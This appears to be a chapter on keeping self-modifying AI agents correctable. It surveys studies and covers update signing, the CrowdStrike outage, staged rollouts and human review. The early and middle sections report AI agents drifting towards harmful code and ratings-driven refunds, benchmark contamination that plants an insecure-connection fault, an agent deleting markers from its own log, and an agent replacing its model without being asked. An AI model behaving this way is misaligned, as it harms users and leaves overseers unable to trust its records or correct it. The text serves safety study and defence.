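Memory can change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay the same. A coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4 per cent without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Part of this effect may come from the longer prompt rather than the strategies' content.

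In another memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of an agent's past actions and the ratings it received, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave seven leading models of 2025 these histories and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, top models repeated the kind of action that had earned good ratings, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, an agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models made no such choices without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading memory, but not how often agents acquire one.

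In another experiment, the same researchers let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its answers to ten test requests stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. The test is coarse, since each request changes the result by ten percentage points. Regular tests would probably catch the slow decline from self-training in time, but if memory can change an agent this abruptly, a test at round 50 is poor evidence of how the agent will behave at round 60.

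Shao and colleagues studied the tools agents write by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could write a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive file. The second task called for a similar tool in a situation with a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. On average across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool itself was faulty in 34.5 per cent of the second tasks, and in another 31.0 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when the agent writes it would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. The researchers recommend scanning new tools and checking them again at each reuse, but did not test this.

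Agents can also take tools from the internet. Researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the samples.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. After 20 rounds of search on coding tasks, the best workflow made three attempts at each task and then combined them into one answer. Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the workflow looks harmless. The researchers found that the combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful. Making three attempts may also reduce refusals by itself. If each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts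 did, it would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, of requests. This is only a rough explanation, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent.

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the self-trained model more safety training. They told the agent with a memory to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and they told the agent that collected tools to check whether a project was safe. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to pay attention to safety.

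| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion weights) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools from the internet (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious projects | No earlier version | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

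For memory and workflow, the remedy restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The instruction about tools worked much better, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The tool case was also the only one in the table without an earlier, safer version for comparison, so it shows that agents are careless about outside code, but not that they become more careless as they change. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

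### Contaminated benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could cause a harmful change in an agent by supplying the benchmark it uses to improve itself. They assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the agent or its language model. They ran three self-modifying systems on contaminated benchmarks, and most of them on clean benchmarks for comparison. They then tested each resulting agent three times on each of ten ordinary held-out programming tasks.

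They looked for code that connects to a website without checking that the site is genuine, which lets someone on the network impersonate the site. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions in each run contained this fault.

| System | Language model | After contaminated benchmarks | After clean benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, unmodified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
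| Self-Improving Coding Agent, unmodified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, unmodified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

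The 30 solutions in a run all came from one agent, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent solutions would. Each result comes from one or two runs of self-modification. Even so, contaminated and clean runs differed completely wherever the attack worked.

The fault also appeared in tasks that did not resemble the benchmark. In five further tasks, connecting to a website was a minor part of a larger job, such as installing a package. Both contaminated Hyperagents agents included the fault in all 15 solutions, while the starting agent never did. One contaminated agent included it even when the task's name contained the word "secure". Roesner and Kohno produced a second fault, which makes a program accept forged data. It appeared in 35 of 48 solutions from Hyperagents, 43 from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and 15 from the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

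The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which the attacker in their scenario could not have done. The original prompt asked only for general improvements, to keep the system from adapting to the benchmark, and appears to have protected against contamination by accident.

The results also depended on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine never used the fault by default, but the other two systems did with the same model. With gpt-oss-120b, the system wrote an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. Some other faults the researchers tried had little success. Nobody yet knows whether a small amount of contamination in a large benchmark would be enough.

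Review by language models did not reliably stop the fault. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three language-model reviewers approved the harmful changes. In one run, the agent pointed out the security problem and proposed a correction, but the correction never took effect. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer told to veto security problems, the reviewer approved the first harmful change, and half of the held-out solutions then had the fault. It objected to the next change, after which all the solutions were safe.

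### What further evolution removed

Thompson's compiler kept its fault even when people gave it clean source code. To see whether contaminated agents behave similarly, Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were faulty afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
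|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark removed nothing because code that skips the check still works normally on an honest website, so it passes the same tests as safe code. The fault survives in these agents because each version starts from the code and instructions of an earlier one and the selection rule doesn't penalise it, whereas Thompson's compiler had a mechanism that actively copied the fault into each new version.

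The general security benchmark did not help either, even though the researchers had added a task involving this fault. The task's wording often failed to trigger the faulty behaviour, so the agents passed it about half the time and had little to gain from removing the fault. Only the benchmark written by people who already knew about the fault had much effect. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept it in a milder, conditional form, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it.

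These results show that a fault can persist for several generations, but not that it is permanent. On the clean and general security benchmarks together, the three systems went through about 36 further generations, and none lost the fault. If each generation had an independent one in twenty chance of losing it, there would still be about a 16 per cent chance of seeing no losses in 36 generations. At the same rate, the fault would almost certainly be gone after 100 generations, but people might be using the agent in the meantime.

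### What a record of the lineage can reveal

An unwanted change can arise by accident, through outside contamination, or because an agent deliberately made it to complete a task without being asked to make it. Finding each kind requires different information about the lineage.

The simplest accidents show up in test results. Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software* describes one in a system built on Hyperagents. While rewriting its code, an agent left some instructions outside the quotation marks, which caused a syntax error. The agent noticed the error but reached its tool-call limit before it could fix the code. The researchers had added a predictor that uses the results of earlier versions to estimate the effect of a change. It predicted that the new version would leave its tasks unfinished, which prompted another revision. The repaired version solved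 11 tasks.

A useful record links each change to the results before and after it, and separates wrong answers from tasks the agent never finished. On 166 held-out tasks, the predictor raised the median success rate over five runs from about 22 to nearly 30 per cent, according to Xataka. Records of old versions can therefore help prevent accidents as well as explain them.

Some unwanted changes do not lower an agent's score. The agent that learned to give refunds got better ratings as its behaviour got worse. Shao and colleagues could trace the cause because they had logs of the conversations. If an agent has a memory, its record therefore has to include each new memory entry and the event that led to it, along with the results of regular tests of behaviour that the ratings don't measure.

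Contamination is harder to detect from scores, because the contaminated and clean agents in Hyperagents all scored perfectly on their own benchmarks. The record needs to identify the exact benchmark used for each version, for example by a digital fingerprint, and keep the text of every change. In the two contaminated Hyperagents runs, the harmful instruction appeared by generation three in one and generation two in the other, so a reviewer comparing successive versions could have found it there. The reviewer could then confirm the source by evolving the same starting agent on a clean benchmark and checking whether the fault reappeared. The record would also show which other versions had used the suspect benchmark and which earlier version was safe to restore.

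An agent can change in ways nobody requested even when its code stays the same. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a September 2026 test by the security company Irregular. An agent asked to repair an application replaced the AI model that both the application and the agent were running on, though nobody had asked it to.

A history of code changes might not show that an agent replaced one model with another. To show this, the record has to include which model was in use at each moment and which request led to each change. A reviewer can then see that someone asked for better answers and that the agent installed a different model. The reviewer still has to judge whether the person would have allowed this, because a request to fix an application rarely lists every acceptable step.

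Sengupta proposes building part of this record into the update process. In this design, the base model stays fixed, and the agent can change only a scaffold, whose versions the system records, and a small add-on that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical test to be accepted, and then receives a certificate that people can audit. The test is "anytime-valid", meaning it remains valid even if someone checks the results after every trial and stops when they look good enough.

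All the changes share a fixed error budget, which limits the total risk of wrongly accepting any of them. If the budget were 5 per cent, the first change could use 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent and so on, so the total would never exceed 5 per cent. But a change's certificate covers only what the test measures. If the benchmark were contaminated, a harmful change could receive a valid certificate because it really would raise the score.

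These records are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed markers from its own log. A separate program therefore has to write the records in a place where the agent has no permission to edit or delete them.

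## How updates reach systems already in use

When people find a harmful instruction in a robot's scaffold, they have to get a corrected version running on every robot that has the fault. Some may be in customers' buildings, switched off or without a network connection. The update channel has to deliver the right program to each robot. It also has to keep out attackers, because anyone who controls the channel can replace the software on every robot at once.

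### From build to report

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has corrected a route script. A remote update then goes through nine steps, any of which can fail. The examples are invented.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A server turns the source code into the file that robots will run | An intruder on the server adds code that is not in the source |
| Test | The maker tries the file in simulation and on a few robots | No test includes a ramp |
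| Sign | Staff use a secret key to sign a description of the file | A thief copies the key, or staff sign the wrong file |
| Send | The robots download the file | An attacker blocks the download or sends last year's file |
| Verify | Each robot checks the signature, the version number and the file itself | The robot's clock is wrong, so it accepts an expired description |
| Install | The robot writes the file into its storage | The battery runs out halfway through |
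| Self-test | The robot starts the new version with its wheels locked | The fault appears only when the robot carries a load |
| Activate | The robot begins to work with the new version | It switches over while passing a group of people |
| Report back | The robot sends the maker its version and any errors | A robot that has crashed sends nothing, just like one that is switched off |

Uptane, an open standard for updating the software in cars and other ground vehicles, sets rules for the later steps of an update. A modern car contains many small computers, called control units, that run the brakes, locks and other parts. Before installing a program, a control unit checks the signed description and then the file. It should install the program only when conditions are safe, for example when the car is parked. If a unit doesn't have room for two programs, the new one overwrites the old one,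 so the unit should first store a copy of the old program elsewhere in the car. Without that copy, the unit may have nothing to run if the installation fails.

The control unit reports back to the maker even if an earlier step failed. It signs the report with a key that no other unit has, and includes a fingerprint of the program now installed, the time and any sign of an attack. The report also contains a number that changes with every update cycle, so an attacker cannot hide a failed update by resending an old report.

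### What a signature shows

To sign a program, the maker's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Staff sign the hash with a private key, and each robot checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show how the program behaves, so every robot will accept a script the maker has signed, even one that blocks the fire exit with boxes.

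Old versions have valid signatures too. Suppose version 8 closed a security hole. An attacker could send the robots version 7, which the maker really did sign, and use the hole again. The Update Framework, a general specification on which Uptane builds, prevents this by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that robots should trust for every role.
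- The targets role signs the name, size and hash of each program that robots may install.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of the targets files.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A robot checking for an update reads the timestamp file, then the snapshot file, then the targets file, and finally downloads the program. It rejects any signed file with a lower version number than one it has already accepted. The snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining files that were never current together, such as a new map and an old script that cannot read it. Every signed file has an expiry date. If an attacker keeps sending old files to hide a new release, the robot will detect the problem when the timestamp file expires, as long as its clock is right.

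These checks also apply to the maker. To return all its robots to version 7, it has to release the old program again with a new, higher version number.

The timestamp key has to be on a server, because an automatic process uses it. Someone who steals only that key can hide new releases for a while but cannot release a program. For the roles that decide which programs robots trust, the specification forbids keys on servers and allows the maker to require several signatures. Suppose each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If one key is enough to release a program, the risk of a false release is also 5 per cent, but if a release needs three of five keys, the risk falls to about 0.12 per cent. The benefit is much smaller if all five keys are in the same safe. If a thief gets enough root keys, The Update Framework advises assuming that attackers have taken over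 the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

Car makers also want to send different software to different cars at short notice, which requires a server that can sign instructions immediately. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems offered either this flexibility or resistance to break-ins, but not both. Uptane provides both by using two repositories. People control the Image repository, which holds the programs and signed descriptions of them, and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automatic, looks up each car in a database and signs a list of the programs the car should install. The car's main control unit accepts a program only if the descriptions from the two repositories match.

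An attacker who breaks into the Director can therefore choose only among programs that people have already signed. If the signed descriptions include a release number and hardware type, as Uptane recommends, the attacker cannot send an older version or brake software meant for another model. Uptane does not guarantee protection against someone who controls both repositories. Some small control units check only the Director's signature and depend on the main unit to compare the two descriptions.

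Neither specification covers what is inside the program. The Update Framework treats the files it delivers as "opaque", and Uptane puts break-ins at the build stage and malicious code inside a trusted package outside its scope. If a fault enters while the maker builds the program and the tests miss it, it will therefore reach the robots with a valid signature.

### Who writes the program

Signed releases work well when a maker's programmers write one program for all the robots, but less well when an AI system writes the programs, either on a central server or inside each robot.

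| | Developers send one program to all robots | A central AI system writes and sends programs | Each robot writes its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can test before use | The program that every robot will run | The same, if all robots get one program, otherwise perhaps only a sample | The system that writes the programs, but few of the programs |
| Who can sign | Staff, with keys kept offline | Staff if releases are rare, an automatic process if they are frequent | Nobody outside the robot |
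| How to recall a faulty program | Replace one version | Replace one version, or search the server's records for every program with the fault | Collect and examine each robot's programs, or delete them all |

If a central AI system writes one script a month for the whole fleet, people can treat that script like one from a programmer. But the system could instead write a different script for each of 10,000 robots every night. At ten minutes per script, staff would need about 1,700 hours to read each night's scripts, so an automatic process would probably sign them instead.

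Uptane's *Best practices* recommends that programs customised for a single device generally come from the Director repository. If the Director's automatic keys alone could authorise these programs, anyone who broke into that server could run any program on a robot, and having two repositories would no longer protect against this. The maker could avoid this by having people sign a library of scripts and letting the AI system choose one for each robot. Uptane was designed for this division of work, but the AI system would no longer write the programs. The maker could instead require a proof with every new program, which each robot would check, though a proof covers only the properties that somebody has specified.

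When each robot writes its own program, there may be no common version to sign, test or recall. A robot can still report its program's hash, but the hash will not match any on the maker's list, so the maker learns only that the program is different unless the robot also sends the code. The maker's own updates become riskier too. If each robot has written a converter for its customer's labels, a change to the camera's image format could break those converters. Uptane requires the Director to account for conflicts between programs, but the Director cannot do so for converters missing from its database.

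Researchers have begun to build robots of this kind. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026) describes HexaAnything, a system that writes its task procedures as code, which people can check, edit and revert to an earlier version. The system accepts a change to its procedures or tools only after automatic checks, tests for new faults and an evaluation by a separate program. It also collects records of successful work, which its developers use to train the next version's planning model. The developers tested it in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and left use in manufacturing to future work. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to correct thousands of such robots once each has its own programs.

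Even when robots write their own scripts, the maker can keep some parts the same on all of them. It can sign and replace the language model, the installer and the wrapper that limits the robots' speed. It can also send a command to delete all self-written scripts and return the robots to the last script they all shared, but they then lose the adaptations they have made since.

### Releasing in stages

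No test before release covers everything that robots will meet in use, so makers often send a new version to a few units first. If a fault strikes each unit independently with probability $p$, the probability that a trial on $n$ units misses it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A trial on 500 units has a probability of $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 per cent, of missing a fault that affects 1 unit in 1,000. With 5,000 units, that probability falls to about 0.7 per cent.

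| Units in the trial | Miss a fault in 1 unit in 10 | Miss a fault in 1 unit in 1,000 | Miss a fault in 1 unit in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 | practically 0 | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

Testing an update on larger and larger groups of units works well because the common faults, which would do the most damage, show up while few units have the new version. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction $p$ of units, the maker needs to test about $3/p$ units, or roughly 3,000 for a fault that affects 1 in 1,000.

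The formula assumes that someone notices the fault every time it occurs. If half of the affected robots fail to report it, the chance of missing it in the trial on 5,000 units rises from 0.7 per cent to about 8 per cent. The maker also has to tell the new fault apart from ordinary breakdowns. If 1 robot in 200 breaks down during the trial anyway, the maker should expect 25 breakdowns among 5,000 robots, give or take about five, and the new fault adds five more. A total of 30 would not look unusual, so the maker would have to examine the causes of the breakdowns to find the fault. A week-long trial will also miss any fault that appears only after a month of use.

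The trial units must also resemble the rest of the fleet, and they may not if each runs a different program. Suppose 100,000 robots each write their own script, and 1 script in 1,000 has a serious fault that always shows. A trial on 5,000 robots will find about five faulty scripts. The maker can repair those five, but about 95 remain among the other robots, and the trial doesn't show which ones. If all the robots ran the same script, one correction would remove the fault everywhere.

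The trial provides some evidence about the system that writes the scripts. If none of the 5,000 robots showed a fault, the maker could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 scripts in 10,000 were faulty. Up to 57 of the other 95,000 robots could still have faulty scripts. The estimate applies only if those robots work in similar conditions, and it becomes out of date as the robots rewrite their scripts.

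### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). The resulting outage disrupted air travel, health care and business.

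On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks, made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new content file. Content files describe suspicious behaviour, and the company sends them out often so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. One type of content could refer to 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The early files did no harm because they had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The new file required a real comparison with the 21st value, so the sensor read past the end of its list, which caused the crash. The sensor includes AI models, but they played no part in the fault.

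Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 cases in the automated test set used a wildcard in the 21st position, so they could not reveal it. A separate program validated the new file but assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike did not run each new file on a real sensor before release, and it did not release these files in stages.

CrowdStrike released the sensor's own code more carefully. It tested new code on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company classed the content files as configuration data, so it released them faster and without these precautions, even though they could crash a computer just as code can. Developers of AI agents could make the same mistake if they release new code in stages but send new prompts or stored instructions to all agents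 at once.

A staged release that began with a handful of ordinary computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault. The fault could crash any Windows computer that received the file and whose sensor had the mismatch, as soon as the operating system next sent a certain kind of notification.

Many computers needed repair by hand because the relevant part of the sensor starts while Windows is still loading, so a computer could crash again before it could download a corrected file. According to TechRadar, administrators had to apply the workaround on each computer unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97 per cent of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, compared with the number online before the update.

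CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It began testing every new content file and releasing it first to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can now decide when and where to install these files. They can also lock a system to a particular version, as IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025) reports. The University of Alabama decided to install updates first on test systems, then on less critical systems, and finally on the rest. But with security software, such delays mean that the last computers to get an update wait longest for protection against new attacks.

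CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* describes another change, a function that detects when a computer crashes repeatedly and puts it into a safe mode. If the computer then stays on long enough to connect, people can again correct it remotely.

Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and had no problems, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. This suggests that variety can limit how many machines a fault affects, and robots that write their own scripts would vary widely. But scripts with different text can still share a fault if the same system wrote them, as happened with the solutions from Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents. A fleet of such robots could therefore share a fault even if there were no common version for the maker to recall.

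### Remote Agent

In May 1999 an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for part of the week, and worked out its own plan on board. The team had only one spacecraft, so it could not try the software on part of a fleet first.

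*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that the team could not test every plan that Remote Agent might write, so they looked for the start times at which the structure of a plan would change. They found 25 and tested 88 cases at, near or between them. The tests revealed two new bugs. They also showed that, for about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, the planner would not finish in time, and the team prepared a procedure for that failure. The spacecraft's own software, or a single command from the ground, could disable Remote Agent completely.

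In the last months before the flight, a board of senior project members also reviewed every proposed change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Many of the rejected changes would have fixed real bugs, but each would have altered a system the team had already tested, with less and less time to retest it. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and plan the experiment so that the bug would not matter.

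The team also ran an identical copy of the planner on the ground to predict what the one on board would do. On 17 May the planner in space produced a sound first plan, but it took a different path to that plan than it had in ground tests. The team found that the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner in space was solving a slightly different problem.

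The next morning Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The programmers had left out code that would have prevented this, but the problem could occur only if certain steps happened in a particular order. The spacecraft was in no danger. The ground team used low-level commands to find out what had happened, then stopped the experiment. They had identified the cause by late that afternoon and soon had a patch.

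Overnight, in about ten hours, the Remote Agent team designed a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining goals and tested it together with a patch for the fault. The managers of Deep Space 1 approved the experiment but decided that the patch had not had enough testing. They considered the fault unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. The experiment ran on 21 May with the old code. A lost message inside the spacecraft left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the team met all its objectives.

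The managers weighed a known fault that had occurred once against unknown faults that a hurried patch might introduce. They could do this because they knew exactly which program was on board and had the same one on the ground. If Remote Agent had been rewriting its own code in flight, the team would first have had to find out what code it was running, using a link that carried about 4,000 bits per second to Earth.

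*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, published by JPL, which ran the mission, quotes a team member as saying that the bug never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. If the fault occurred in 1 run in 1,000, the chance of missing it in 3,000 runs would have been about 5 per cent, and the chance of seeing it on the first run in space 0.1 per cent. It is more likely that the timing on the spacecraft differed from that on the ground than that the team was very unlucky. When real conditions differ from test conditions, a large number of successful tests is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation for staged releases suggests.

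### When the channel fails or cannot reach a copy

The update channel is the quickest way to correct a fleet and also one of the most valuable targets for an attacker, who can misuse it without installing anything. In a fast-forward attack, someone with stolen keys signs files with extremely high version numbers. The robots' protection against old versions then makes them reject every genuine update as out of date. Uptane lets the fleet recover, but only if the root keys are still safe. When the root role replaces the stolen snapshot or timestamp keys, each control unit deletes its old snapshot and timestamp files and accepts lower version numbers again.

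A self-modifying agent could also damage the update channel by accident. If it has permission to edit the installer or the list of trusted keys, it might remove a check that slows it down. The installer and the key list therefore need the same protection from the agent as its lineage records.

Some units miss updates because they are offline. A car may spend two years in a garage while the maker replaces its signing keys several times. Uptane therefore requires each new list of root keys to be signed with both the old keys and the new ones. When the car reconnects, it can check the lists in order, from the last one it has to the current one. The maker can also send a correction without a network, for example by mailing USB drives to owners and dealers.

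The car keeps running its old program until it receives an update. An expired file prevents the car from accepting an update but doesn't stop the old program. If 2 per cent of 10,000 robots are offline when the maker corrects a dangerous script, 200 robots will keep using the dangerous version. The maker can see which robots have not reported the new version, but not whether they are in use or in storage.

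People may also have copied the program to machines that were never in the fleet. If a copy's new owner has removed the updater or replaced the keys it trusts, the maker's corrections will not reach that copy.

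## Human review, shutdown and return to an earlier version

A maker may never reach every copy of a faulty program, so it is better to find the fault before release. People can look for faults by reading the changes a system proposes. If they miss one, they can still stop the system or restore an earlier version, though neither undoes everything the fault has caused.

### Every change, a class of changes or a sample

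Suppose an AI system writes 400 changes a day to the warehouse robots' software and the maker's staff can review 250. If every change needs approval, the queue grows by 150 a day. After ten days, 1,500 changes are waiting, and a new one waits six days for review. The maker can slow the system down, hire more reviewers or ask the current ones to read faster. If ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, reviewing all 400 changes would cut the time for each from about 19 minutes to 12.

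The queue causes another problem if each change builds on the last. A system that waits for approval before it writes its next change can't make more than 250 a day. If it doesn't wait, then by the time a reviewer rejects change 2,500 on the tenth day, the system will have built 1,500 more on top of it.

People can also approve a class of changes in advance, such as updates to the map of the aisles, and read only the rest. If 150 of the 400 daily changes belong to approved classes, the reviewers can keep up. Regulators use a similar method for planned changes to some products. The safety of this approach depends on how people define the class and who decides which changes belong to it. CrowdStrike released its faulty content file quickly because it classed such files as configuration data. A rule that software can check, such as "needs no network access", is safer than letting the system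 label its own changes.

Open-source projects already review some kinds of change less often than others. Contributors propose changes as pull requests, which other people can review before someone merges them into the shared code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that most projects merge almost nothing without review. Among projects that do merge changes without review, 69 per cent of AI agents' changes to tests were merged that way, compared with 41 per cent of their reorganisations of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. The paper suggests that projects skip review for the changes they consider least risky. That is sensible for ordinary software, but in a system that selects its own versions, the tests are part of the scorer, so an unreviewed change to a test can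 affect which later versions the system keeps.

In an audit, changes go into use without approval and people read a random sample of them afterwards. If 1 per cent of changes are faulty and the auditor recognises every fault, the probability that a sample of $n$ changes reveals at least one is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

If one change in 100 is faulty, an auditor who recognises every fault has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 changes, and about a 95 per cent chance in a sample of 300. An auditor who recognises only half of the faults has a 39 per cent chance with 100 changes and a 78 per cent chance with 300. The maker's staff can read 300 changes in little more than a day.

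The table compares the three methods over ten days, in which the system writes 4,000 changes, about 40 of them faulty. It assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the changes they read.

| Method | Changes people read | Faulty changes that go into use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 2,500, while 1,500 wait | None | The queue keeps growing |
| Approve a class of 150 a day in advance | 2,500 | About 15, if the class is as faulty as the rest | A dangerous change may fit the class |
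| Audit 300 at random | 300, after they are in use | About 40, of which the audit finds about 3 | Most faults stay in use |

Auditing works well for discovering that a system has begun to produce faulty changes, but it is unlikely to stop one rare and dangerous change. The maker can combine the methods by reading every change to the braking code, approving map updates as a class and auditing a sample of those updates to check that the class is still safe.

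*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing people's understanding of AI research as well as the research itself. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the way a company trains its models, and question the staff responsible for it at short notice. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its decisions. Nobody would have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

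If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it would also have to roll back the affected releases. If staff did not understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 5 per cent, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

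No company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They also acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail its staff. Even a pass from an honest auditor would be limited evidence of safety, because people can understand a change well and still overlook a fault in it. But staff who cannot explain a change are poorly placed to correct it, so the audits would test part of people's ability to control the system that reading the code alone does not.

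### The load on reviewers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Somebody still has to read the extra lines even if they add little, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck.

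Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change before anyone can merge it. Fortune (2026) reports a similar account from Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so automated review can catch bugs that people miss. The test does not show how many faults people catch that the automated reviewer would miss, which a company would need to know before replacing human review with automated review.

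All these figures come from Anthropic. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note that several leading developers say AI writes most of their new code. However, companies do not report systematically on how much of their research AI has automated, or how much of their models' progress comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of this work people still check.

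The most detailed outside evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

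| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

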